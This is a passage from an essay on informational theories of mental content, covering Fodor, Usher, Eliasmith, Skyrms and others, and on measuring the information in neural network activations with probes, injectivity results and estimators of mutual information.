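Fodor offered his own solution in 1987 and revised it over several years. He started from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. Cows at night set off the unit only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows at night would stop too. But if a better camera stopped the confusion with cows, horses would still set it off. In outline, a state means $X$ if:

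1. It is a law that $X$s cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because $X$s do, and $X$s would still cause the state if that other thing stopped doing so.
3. The dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did earlier, but that doesn't make salivation mean "food". The theory also handles the question about Fido, who makes people think of dogs only because dogs in general do.

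Adams argues that this is a theory of laws that uses none of the mathematics of information, and he seems to be right. Two networks could have the same probabilities for the horse unit even if dark cows activate it through the horse-detecting mechanism in the first network and by a separate route in the second. Fodor's conditions could give the unit the content "horse" only in the first network, but a researcher couldn't distinguish the networks from frequencies alone. The researcher would have to change the link between one animal and the unit and see whether the other animal's link survived.

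But even in the first network, the conditions may assign the wrong meaning. Suppose the shared machinery responds to an outline. Cutting the link between the outline and the unit would stop horses from activating the unit, but if horses changed shape, the outline would still activate it. The link from horses depends on the link from the outline, and not the other way round, so under these conditions the unit means the outline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for the retinal image of a dog. If there are many such images, there may be no single link on which all the others depend, and then the conditions assign no meaning.

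Several critics have also asked why the dependence should hold. The natural answer, that the unit means "horse" and the network mistakes the cow for a horse, is circular because it uses meaning to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain meaning. Explaining the dependence by shared machinery avoids the circularity but brings back the problem of the outline.

Some causes of a brain state don't depend on the link between dogs and that state. A microelectrode can set off the state directly, whether or not dogs do, much as researchers can add a vector to a language model's activations. The theory also doesn't settle whether a state means rabbits or rabbit parts, since there is no possible situation in which the state's link to one breaks and its link to the other holds.

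Fodor replied to many such cases that he was offering sufficient conditions for meaning. He wanted to show that a physical state *could* have meaning, not that actual states get their meaning this way. This protects the theory from counterexamples in which a state has meaning without satisfying his conditions, but it also makes the theory much less useful for working out what an actual state means.

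### What changes if high probability is enough

Suppose that we follow Suppes and let a signal carry information when the probability is merely high. If we keep Dretske's rule about the most specific fact, the content of the horse unit's firing depends on where we set the bar:

| Required probability | Most specific content of the firing |
|---|---|
| 1 | "horse or cow at night" |
| 0.8 | "horse", tied with "horse by day or cow at night" |
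| 0.6 | "horse by day" |

With a threshold of 0.8, the unit can now make a mistake. "Horse" has a probability of 0.83 when the unit fires, and it is false when a cow at night sets the unit off. But "horse by day or cow at night" has the same probability, and neither implies the other. Together they imply "horse by day", whose probability of 0.67 is below the threshold. Dretske warned about this problem with combined facts. We could exclude the odd candidate because it seems unnatural, but the probabilities don't justify excluding it or setting the threshold at 0.8.

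Without the rule about specific facts, lowering the required probability doesn't solve the disjunction problem. "Horse or cow at night" is at least as probable as "horse", so it meets the requirement whenever "horse" does.

It is less clear whether relaxing the requirement of certainty solves the problem of the causal chain. Roche and Sober construct a case in which a state makes a distant object 0.68 probable and the nearer cause only 0.63 probable, so a threshold of 0.65 would select the object. But they find that relaxing the requirement doesn't give a rule that solves both this problem and the disjunction problem. Relaxing it also doesn't help with the horse unit, because the unit's firing still makes it certain that the picture is one of the pixel patterns that trigger the unit.

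Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are equally probable given any signal, so no threshold can separate them. A signal also can't make it probable that a unicorn is present if there is no chance of one being there.

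## Assigning each signal the content it is most informative about

If no fixed level of probability gives a signal the right content, a theory can drop the threshold and compare candidate contents with each other. A signal then means whatever it is most strongly linked to, even if the link is weak, so the signal can occur when its content is absent. The psychologist Marius Usher and the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith each proposed a theory of this kind around 2000.

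### Two rules for choosing the strongest link

According to Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. On his theory, a state $R_i$ represents $S_i$ if, for every other candidate $S_j$ and every other state $R_j$,

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j)$$

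To apply this, we need a table of how often each state occurs together with each thing. We first find the thing that sets off the state most reliably, then check that no other state is better evidence for that thing. The second step matters when an animal has one state for dogs and another for mammals in general. Dogs might set off the mammal state more reliably than any other animal does, but the dog state is better evidence of a dog.

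Usher bases these comparisons on mutual information. Dividing $P(R \mid S)$ by $P(R)$ and taking the logarithm gives the pointwise mutual information, which is the information one particular state carries about one particular thing. Pointwise mutual information ranks the candidates in the same order as the probabilities in his first condition.

*Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004), a later reply to a rival theory, explains why Usher's rule uses the probability of the state given the thing, rather than the probability of the thing given the state. Nervous animals raise many false alarms. Suppose a predator is near 1 percent of the time and sets off an animal's alarm state in 95 percent of those cases. Wind moves the grass another 20 percent of the time and sets off the alarm in a fifth of those cases. Wind then causes about four in five alarms. But a predator is much more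 likely than wind to set off the alarm when present, so Usher's rule gives the alarm the content "predator".

Eliasmith (2005), *Neurosemantics and categories*, defines the content of a state (he calls it the "referent") as the set of causes with which the state has the highest statistical dependence, measured by mutual information. He complains that neuroscientists usually show an animal a known stimulus and record the response, which gives the probability of the response given the stimulus. The animal faces the opposite problem, since it has only the response and must work out what is there. Both conditional probabilities and the mutual information can be calculated from the joint distribution, the table of how often each stimulus and response occur together. His procedure calculates the mutual information between the state and each candidate set of causes, then selects the set with the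 highest value.

The two rules can assign different contents to the same signal. In the alarm example, the mutual information is 0.04 bits for "predator" and 0.07 bits for "wind", because wind is much more common. A rule that maximizes mutual information would assign the alarm the content "wind". If the wind blew only one time in twenty, the same rule would assign it "predator", even though the animal had not changed.

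### What the rules say about the horse unit

Eliasmith's candidate contents are sets of causes, so they include "horse or cow at night". The horse unit carries 0.97 bits about that property and 0.61 bits about "horse". His rule therefore assigns the unit the content "horse or cow at night". This brings back the disjunction problem, because firing at a cow in the dark counts as correct.

The same thing happens for any unit whose output depends only on its input. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the unit's entropy minus the uncertainty about the unit that remains once the property is known. Its maximum is therefore the unit's entropy. The property "whatever makes this unit fire" always reaches that maximum, because knowing whether it holds leaves no uncertainty about what the unit does.

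Eliasmith's rule does better when confusion is occasional. Suppose cows at night set off the unit only one time in five. The mutual information is then 0.88 bits for "horse" and 0.66 for "horse or cow at night", so under the rule the unit means "horse" and is sometimes wrong. Once cows at night set it off more than about half the time, the broader content has the higher mutual information, and responding to those cows no longer counts as an error. This seems backwards to me, because a network that nearly always confuses the two animals in the dark is making a worse mistake than one that occasionally does.

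Usher's rule gives a better answer if the only candidates are "horse" and "cow". The unit fires at every horse and at one cow in five, so the rule assigns it "horse". But the unit also fires whenever "horse or cow at night" holds, so adding that candidate produces a tie and the rule assigns it no content. "Horse by day" and "cow at night" also tie with "horse".

If the unit missed even one in ten horses at night, the tie would break in favor of "horse by day", and firing at a horse after dark would count as a mistake. A broad category's chance of setting off the unit is an average of the chances for its subcategories, so at least one subcategory always has a chance at least as high. Usher's first condition can therefore favor contents that are too narrow, the opposite of the problem that mutual information can cause.

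*Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) gives a signal the content whose probability the signal raises by the largest proportion. This is equivalent to Usher's first comparison, because $P(S \mid R)/P(S)$ always equals $P(R \mid S)/P(R)$. When candidates tie, Weissglass joins them with "or", so the signal still gets a content. But when the horse unit fires, the probabilities of a horse by day, a horse by night and a cow by night all rise by the same factor, five thirds, so joining them gives "horse or cow at night" again.

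One response is to keep odd candidates off the list. The philosopher Robert Rupert allows only natural kinds, meaning kinds that are useful in a science's explanations. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) keeps the rule of highest mutual information but limits the candidates to those relevant to what the system does. For a neuron involved in recognizing faces, the candidates might be the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but the content then depends in large part on which candidates are listed, and the probabilities don't determine that.

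### Mimics, nearer causes and duplicates

*Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, by Artiga and Sebastián, gives the most detailed critique of these theories. It starts with the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator has an internal state that makes it avoid bees, and that bees and droneflies each trigger this state 60 percent of the time. If 40 percent of these insects are bees and 60 percent are droneflies, droneflies cause most occurrences of the state. Yet the state seems to mean "bee", or perhaps "dangerous insect". Otherwise it is hard to explain why the predator avoids droneflies, which it could safely eat.

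Usher's first condition requires bees to set off the state more often than droneflies do, but here both set it off equally often. Bees might even set it off less often. When mimics are common, predators have more reason to risk attacking anything that looks like a bee, so bees could gain by evolving a different look.

Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories let content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a predator's state means. This objection is fair to maximizing mutual information, as the alarm example shows, but less fair to Usher's first condition, which compares how reliably each insect triggers the state, regardless of how many there are.

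A defender could say that the state means "bee-looking thing", which covers both bees and droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián reply that people can think about bees, not just bee-looking things, even where most of what they take for bees are droneflies.

That defense also leads to the problem of the causal chain. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds strongly to faces. But its activity probably depends even more closely on earlier brain activity that faces cause, so if a signal represents whatever it is most strongly linked to, the area would represent that earlier activity instead of faces. Eliasmith anticipates this and excludes causes that belong to the system's own computations. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this still allows the area to represent the light reaching the eye, or "face-looking thing". The exclusion also rules out too much, since some brain states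 do represent other states of the brain or body.

For a neural network, the difficulty follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a horse can affect a unit only through the pixels of a picture, the unit can't carry more information about the horse than about the pixels. A rule that assigns each unit the content with the highest mutual information will therefore never rank the horse above a full description of the picture.

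Assigning each state a single content causes problems even when the state doesn't misrepresent anything. Certain mixtures of light wavelengths look identical to people because they affect the eye's three types of color receptor in the same way. A brain state that represents their shared color should include all of these mixtures in its content. But if one mixture sets off the state slightly more often, Usher's first condition assigns the state only that mixture.

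His second condition has a similar effect on duplicate representations. The visual and auditory parts of the brain might both represent the path of a moving object. But under this condition, if the visual state is slightly better evidence for the path, the auditory state doesn't represent it at all.

Rupert suggested accepting near-ties. This helps with the wavelengths, but it would also make the predator's state mean "bee or dronefly". A theory has to distinguish a state that means two things from a state that means one but is regularly triggered by the other. It needs something besides how often each thing triggers the state to do so.

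### Skyrms's signals and their content

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied content using signalling games, a model he took from David Lewis. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both then get a payoff that depends on the state and the act. A simple version has two states, two signals and two acts, and both players earn a point when the act suits the state. The signals mean nothing at first, but if the players tend to repeat whatever earned points, they can settle on a code without explicitly agreeing on it.

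Instead of choosing one winner, Skyrms lists how a signal changes the probability of every state. For a signal $s$ and states $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, the content is the vector

$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{P(w_1 \mid s)}{P(w_1)},\; \log_2\frac{P(w_2 \mid s)}{P(w_2)},\; \ldots \right\rangle$$

Each entry is a pointwise mutual information. It is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes it less likely and zero if it makes no difference. When the horse unit fires, the entries are:

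| Input | Probability before | Probability after firing | Entry (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Horse by night | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Cow by day | 0.4 | 0 | minus infinity |
| Cow by night | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The vector preserves much more information than a single number does. Skyrms gets an ordinary statement from it by looking at what the signal rules out. The firing rules out a cow by day, so its content is that the picture shows a horse or a cow at night. Under this method a signal can never be false, because anything that occurs with a signal has a nonzero probability given that signal.

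Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that this vector was already implicit in Shannon's theory. Alan Turing and his colleagues used the same logarithm of a ratio to break German codes during the Second World War. They wanted to know how strongly an intercepted string of letters favored one interpretation over another, so they needed the information in particular signals, not an average. Isaac takes the vector to be the meaning of a natural sign, in the sense that smoke means fire. The vector for smoke contains everything an observer could infer from the smoke, and two signs are close in meaning if their vectors are close.

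Isaac's practical evidence comes from John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy's work on language. They built word vectors from how much each word raises the probability of other words nearby. They tried many ways of recording these statistics and tested them on tasks such as the synonym questions in an English exam. The best method used Skyrms's quantity with every negative entry set to zero. The same quantity did worst when the negative entries were kept, which Isaac attributes to unreliable counts from too little text.

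This is good evidence that the vectors capture relations between words. But it doesn't show that they capture what the words are about. Isaac agrees that a word's vector gives information about other words, not about the world.

Isaac's account also changes what counts as an error. Smoke from damp grass raises the probability of fire even if there is no fire, because smoke and fire usually go together, so Isaac sees no error there. Skyrms discusses fireflies that imitate another species' mating signal and eat the males that respond. The signal raises the probability of both a mate and a predator, so he calls it a kind of half-truth.

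Isaac suggests that a real mismatch would require the probabilities themselves to change. Suppose the horse unit's vector comes from a period when all the pictures were taken by day, so that firing made a horse certain. If night-time pictures are added later, the old vector no longer fits the world. But because the error is in the probabilities, the vector is then wrong every time the unit fires, even when the picture shows a horse, and firing at a cow isn't singled out as the mistake. The proposal also needs a way to decide which period sets the content, much as Dretske's learning period did. Isaac leaves a full account of changing probabilities to future work.

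### Why an average cannot give the content of one signal

Mann (2024), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, separates three quantities that people often confuse. Pointwise mutual information is defined for one signal and one state. Averaging it over the states, weighted by their probabilities given the signal, gives the information that one signal carries about the whole set of states. Averaging again over the signals gives mutual information.

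For the horse unit, firing carries 0.74 bits about which of the four kinds of picture is present. Silence carries 1.32 bits, because it leaves only a cow by day. The unit fires 60 percent of the time, so the mutual information is

$$0.6 \times 0.74 + 0.4 \times 1.32 = 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

More than half of that total comes from silence, so the figure of 0.97 bits describes neither signal. We also can't recover the two vectors from it, because wiring the unit backwards would swap them without changing the figure. Isaac makes the general point that averaging erases a signal's particular content.

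The maximum rules are meant to avoid this by comparing averages for different candidates. The comparison does produce a content, but it shows only which way of dividing up the inputs best matches the unit's behavior over all cases.

### What the receiver gains from a signal

Communication theory still involves content. Engineered signals stand for messages, as the dot in Morse code stands for E. In *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, Mann (2023) argues that what these signals stand for explains how the receiver reproduces the right message.

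Mann accepts that mutual information can't distinguish a signal from a cue, which is informative but wasn't produced to inform. For example, the waggle dance of bees is a signal because it evolved to direct other bees to food, while the sun's position is a cue that bees use to navigate.

But communication theory contains more than this measure. One of Shannon's theorems concerns how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a message after noise corrupts the signal. Another gives the lowest rate at which the sender can transmit if the receiver needs to get only, say, four results in five right. Both assume a sender who can change the code to help the receiver, so they apply to signals but not cues.

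Mutual information also helps to explain behavior. John Kelly proved in 1956 that it limits how much a receiver can gain from a signal. Suppose someone bets repeatedly, at even odds, on whether the next picture shows a horse. Without information, the bettor can't expect the money to grow. By watching the horse unit and betting in proportion to the probabilities, the bettor can gain 0.61 bits per bet, so the money grows by about half each time on average over a long run.

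This explains why a receiver would learn to respond to the unit. Mann compares it to Dretske's distinction between what triggers a behavior and what set up the connection between trigger and behavior. Here the unit's firing triggers the bet, and the information the unit carries about horses explains why the bettor came to rely on it.

But the amount of information a signal carries doesn't determine what the bettor relies on the signal for. Suppose a farm's horses always stay in the barn and its cows come in only at night. "Horse or cow at night" then covers the same cases as "animal in the barn". A rider uses the unit to decide when to fetch a saddle, and a farmer uses it to decide when to put feed in the barn. If the unit fires for a cow at night, the rider fetches a saddle for nothing, but the farmer is right to put out feed. The unit and the probabilities are the same for both, so only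 the payoffs can make the firing a mistake for the rider but not for the farmer.

Mann agrees that a signal's content doesn't come from correlations. He holds that the content of engineered signals comes from the code, and he extends this to signals that nobody designed by adopting teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function.

Payoffs can also favor a narrow content over a broad one. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, by Sober, Shapiro and Roche, defends the view that a belief has a content when the two are positively correlated. This view easily allows for false beliefs. The paper identifies circumstances in which natural selection leads organisms to form beliefs with the content "X" rather than "X or Y". A state that means "horse" is more useful to the rider than one that means "horse or cow at night", and selection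 can act on that difference.

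## Measuring the information in a network's activations

The horse unit has two states, and the table gives the probability of every case, so its mutual information with "horse" is easy to calculate. A language model's activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and two different texts almost never produce the same list. Researchers therefore can't tabulate how often each activation occurs with each property, so they train a probe and convert its errors into a number of bits.

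### From a probe's errors to bits

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property and collect inputs with labels for it, such as sentences marked as past tense or not.
2. Run the network on these inputs and record its activations at some layer.
3. Train a probe on most of the activations to give a probability for each label.
4. Measure the probe's loss on the remaining inputs.

The loss on one input is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0 bits. If it is 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if it is 1/100, the loss is 6.6 bits. Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing its losses by 0.693 converts them to bits. The average loss over all inputs is the cross-entropy.

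Let $Y$ be the property, $A$ the activation and $H_q(Y \mid A)$ the cross-entropy of a probe $q$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

$$H_q(Y \mid A) = H(Y \mid A) + D$$

The first part is the conditional entropy, which even a perfect probe can't reduce. The second part, $D$, is the extra cost of the probe's wrong probabilities (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's). $D$ is never negative, so the loss is at least as large as $H(Y \mid A)$. That gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

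$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) \;\ge\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid A)$$

Suppose half the sentences are in the past tense, so tense has an entropy of 1 bit. If the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about tense, and at most 1 bit.

The bound depends on the probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose one probe reads the horse unit and correctly gives "horse" a probability of 5/6 whenever the unit fires. Its loss is 0.39 bits, so the bound is 0.61 bits, which is exactly the information the unit carries. A second, overconfident probe gives "horse" a probability of 0.99 in the same cases. Both probes identify the animal correctly nine times in ten, but the second has a loss of 0.67 bits, so its bound is only 0.33 bits.

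Because the bound works in only one direction, a low loss shows that the information is in the activations, but a high loss may just mean the probe is bad.

### Why a bigger probe is better

Suppose a researcher replaces the tense probe with a large neural network and the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05 bits, raising the bound from 0.8 to 0.95 bits. Apart from chance variation in the test inputs, neither bound can exceed the true mutual information, so the probe with the lower loss always gives the closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers measuring mutual information should use the best probe they can train, however large.

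This went against common practice. Many researchers preferred simple probes because they worried that a large one would learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the network had encoded. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, for mutual information, learning the task and revealing what the network encoded are the same thing. The probe's only input is the activation. If the activation carried no information about tense, even an enormous probe could do no better on new sentences than guess from how common the past tense is.

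I think this reply is right about the *amount* of information. But people who prefer simple probes often want to know whether the network represents that information in an easily readable form, and answering that requires a measure of usable information instead.

### Processing cannot add information

The data-processing inequality, which stops a unit from carrying more information about a horse than about the picture's pixels, applies to whole activations as well. If someone calculates $f(A)$ from the activation alone, then for any property $Y$

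$$I(Y; f(A)) \le I(Y;A)$$

Anyone who has $A$ can calculate $f(A)$, so they can work out from $A$ anything they could work out from $f(A)$. Doubling every number in an activation loses no information, because halving them restores the original, but keeping only the plus and minus signs usually loses some.

Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of the previous layer. So the information that a whole layer carries about a property of the input can't increase from one layer to the next.

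Probe results often seem to break this rule. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) trained linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, on a speech model with 24 layers to identify which of 76 words a clip contained. The estimated information rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. Choi and colleagues attribute the rise to the weakness of the probe. In their account, the middle layers contain no more information about the word than earlier layers do, but they arrange it so that a linear probe can use it. Retraining all the later layers to serve as the probe gave higher estimates.

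Pimentel and colleagues applied the inequality to BERT and got a result that made them doubt whether probing makes sense. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. There is then a function, BERT⁻¹, that turns the activations back into the sentence $S$, and

$$I(Y;S) \;\ge\; I(Y;\text{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I(Y;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(Y;S)$$

Both steps follow from the inequality, applied once to BERT and once to its inverse. The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's activations therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence's wording determines its grammar, which is a property of the language, not of BERT.

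### A test in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues still ran the experiment, using BERT and eleven languages ranging from English to Basque and Tamil. As a control, they used static word vectors from fastText, which don't depend on the surrounding sentence. They tested each word's part of speech and its dependency label, which describes its grammatical relation to another word. The dependency label depends more on context than part of speech does. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love".

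| Property and language | Entropy (bits) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Gain from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

BERT's largest gain over fastText on dependency labels was in English, at about 12 percent of the labels' entropy. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The gains are small because the words alone largely predict the labels, so they don't show that BERT had learned little grammar.

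The negative gain in Turkish can't be real. If activations are unique, BERT's activation identifies the word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT can't carry less information than fastText. The error came from the probes, even though each estimate used the best of 50.

### Different texts give different activations

Pimentel and colleagues had only a rough argument for their assumption that different sentences produce different activations. Sentences can be listed one by one, while activations range over a continuous space, so two sentences seem extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same activations. But a network's activations aren't random, and some of its steps, taken alone, turn different inputs into the same output.

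In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. (BERT has a different design, so their theorem doesn't cover it.) A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. The theorem concerns a network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values and then go through any finite number of ordinary training steps. With probability 1, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token of the final layer. In outline, the proof runs:

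1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. The usual components of a transformer make this function very smooth (in mathematical terms, real-analytic).
2. A function of this kind is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case, and it is always possible to construct one. If the prompts first differ at the fifth token, for example, we can make the last token copy its information almost entirely from there.
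4. Random starting weights have no chance of landing on a set with no volume. A training step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't squash the region onto such a set.

The vocabulary and the length of a prompt are limited, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

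Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one token at a time. They again found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

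Finally, they recovered the text itself. In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so their program can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activation, then move on to the second, and so on. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, an early and fairly small model, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reran the program on their own prompts and also recovered every one exactly.

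### The same figure at every layer

If the activations identify the prompt, the argument about BERT applies to these models too. The full activation then has the same mutual information with any property of the input as the text does. This quantity is therefore the same before and after training, and at every layer where different prompts give different activations.

If every prompt in a set contains a 50-digit number, and half of these numbers are prime, the text of each prompt determines whether its number is prime, although working it out takes some calculation. The activations then carry a full bit of information about primality, even in the first layer of an untrained network with random weights, and nobody would say that such a network represents prime numbers.

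If a paper reports that the tenth layer carries more information about a property than the fifth, the difference must come from the probe, from rounding or from measuring only part of each layer. The amount of information the activation carries about the property then depends on the texts and labels, not on the network.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, works out the result layer by layer for the last token. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or collisions occur only for a negligible set of weights. The first case does arise before the model has moved any information between tokens, because the last token's activation then reflects only that token and its position. At the other end of the network, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the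 model's output. The full list of probabilities for the next token also identifies the prompt, so it too carries every property that the text settles.

A similar problem had already come up in research on how networks learn. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that layers lose information about their input during a later phase of training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) pointed out that the true amount of information in the networks they studied couldn't have changed in this way, because it is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. A later review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), calls this quantity "vacuous". Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured a loss because they had sorted each unit's output into bins, so that nearby values counted as equal. The measured loss may still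 reveal something about how activations cluster, but the finding depends on the size of the bins.

### Single units, rounding and noise

All of this applies to full activations. A single unit is a function of the activation, so by the data-processing inequality it can carry less information than the whole, but not more. Two units in the same layer can also carry different amounts. The horse unit carries 0.61 bits even if its layer as a whole carries the full bit.

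The amount of information we measure in a unit or direction depends on how precisely we read its value. With unlimited precision, the position along a typical direction would distinguish every prompt in a finite set, because two prompts would almost never have exactly the same position. In a real computer, a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so it can carry at most 16 bits of information in total. If we record only whether a unit fires, it can carry at most 1 bit.

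Rounding can also make the full activations of two prompts collide. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to different precisions. At 8 bits per number, none of the sampled prompts collided, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. A collision matters for a property only if the two prompts differ in that property. If both are in French, the collision loses no information about their language.

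Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that, under certain assumptions about how a model encodes position, a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated produce activations that get closer and closer as the sequence grows. The activations stay distinct in exact arithmetic, but at ordinary precision the computer eventually rounds them to the same numbers. This may help explain some failures at copying. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

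Noise has a similar effect. Von Strauss shows that activations stay distinct as long as each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In Nikolaou and colleagues' sample, the closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, so a shift of 0.0005 in each could make them coincide. Once we add noise or round the numbers, mutual information can differ between layers again, but the result depends on how much noise we add.

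### Estimating mutual information directly

Estimating mutual information by counting, without a probe, gives a misleading result if every activation in a data set is unique. Each activation then occurs with exactly one label, so counting leaves no uncertainty about the label. The estimate equals the label's full entropy, even if the labels came from tossing a coin. A probe avoids this mistake because researchers test it on new inputs, where it can't predict coin tosses. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes the same problem for a layer's own entropy. In a network with unlimited precision, the entropy at every layer is the logarithm of the number of inputs, or 10 bits for 1,024 inputs.

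Other estimators assume that probabilities change smoothly, so they use nearby activations to estimate how likely each one is. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains that the number of samples these estimators need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Many methods fail above about ten dimensions, and an activation has thousands.

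Newer estimators train a neural network to tell real pairs of values from shuffled ones. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that there are no accepted tests for detecting when these estimators fail. One popular version can't give an estimate above about 7 bits when it processes 128 samples at a time, even if the true value is higher. The researchers propose checks that make the estimates more reliable, such as repeating them on smaller subsets of the data to see whether they drift. Their method works when a few hidden variables account for the relationship between the two quantities, but users may not know in advance whether this is true.

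The number of samples also limits how large a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can be. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that if a method's lower bound is correct at least 99 percent of the time for any probability distribution, then with $N$ samples it will almost never exceed $2 \ln N + 5$ nats. For 10,000 samples, that is about 34 bits. This limit doesn't matter for a 1-bit property such as tense, but it rules out guaranteed estimates of how much information an activation carries about a whole text, which can be hundreds of bits.

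Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, used one of the neural estimators to measure how much information BERT's activations carry about a sentence's entire grammatical tree. They point out that raw figures aren't comparable between properties, since 2 bits may be nearly all the information about one property and a small part of it for another, so they report each figure as a share of the most their estimator could find. This correction is sensible, but McAllester and Stratos had already found an error in the proof that the estimator Hou and Sachan chose needs only a modest number of samples.

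### What a trained decoder can recover

Information that is certainly present in an activation may still be very hard to extract. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze small language models and trained a second network to rebuild a text of up to 512 tokens from the activation at its last token. The second network got 5.0 percent of the tokens right when the frozen model was a trained transformer and 4.7 percent when it was an untrained one. It got about a third right when the frozen model had been trained to reproduce its input instead of predicting the next token.

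Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token, but their program had the activations at all positions and could run the model to check each guess. Badger's decoder had only one activation and limited training. If all three of his transformers give different texts different activations, then their activations have the same mutual information with the text, and the difference between 5 percent and a third comes from how easily a decoder of that size can learn to recover the text from an activation.

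## Counting only the information that a limited reader can extract

Mutual information can't reflect differences like the one Badger found, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaced this reader with one that can use only a specified set of decoders.

Call the set $\mathcal{V}$. It might contain all linear probes, for example. Each decoder $f$ takes an activation $A$ and gives a probability for every possible label. The reader may also ignore the activation, so having it never hurts. The reader's remaining uncertainty about a property $Y$ is the average loss of the best decoder in the set:

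$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[A](Y)\right]$$

The reader's uncertainty without the activation, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$, is the loss of the best decoder that ignores it. Usable information, also called V-information, is the drop:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, this measure equals mutual information. With a suitable set of linear decoders for a numerical property, it is proportional to $R^2$, the share of the property's variation that a linear regression explains.

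A probe's loss estimates usable information directly, as long as training finds nearly the best probe in the set, whereas it gives only a lower bound on mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that the error of this estimate typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, if the set of probes isn't too complex.

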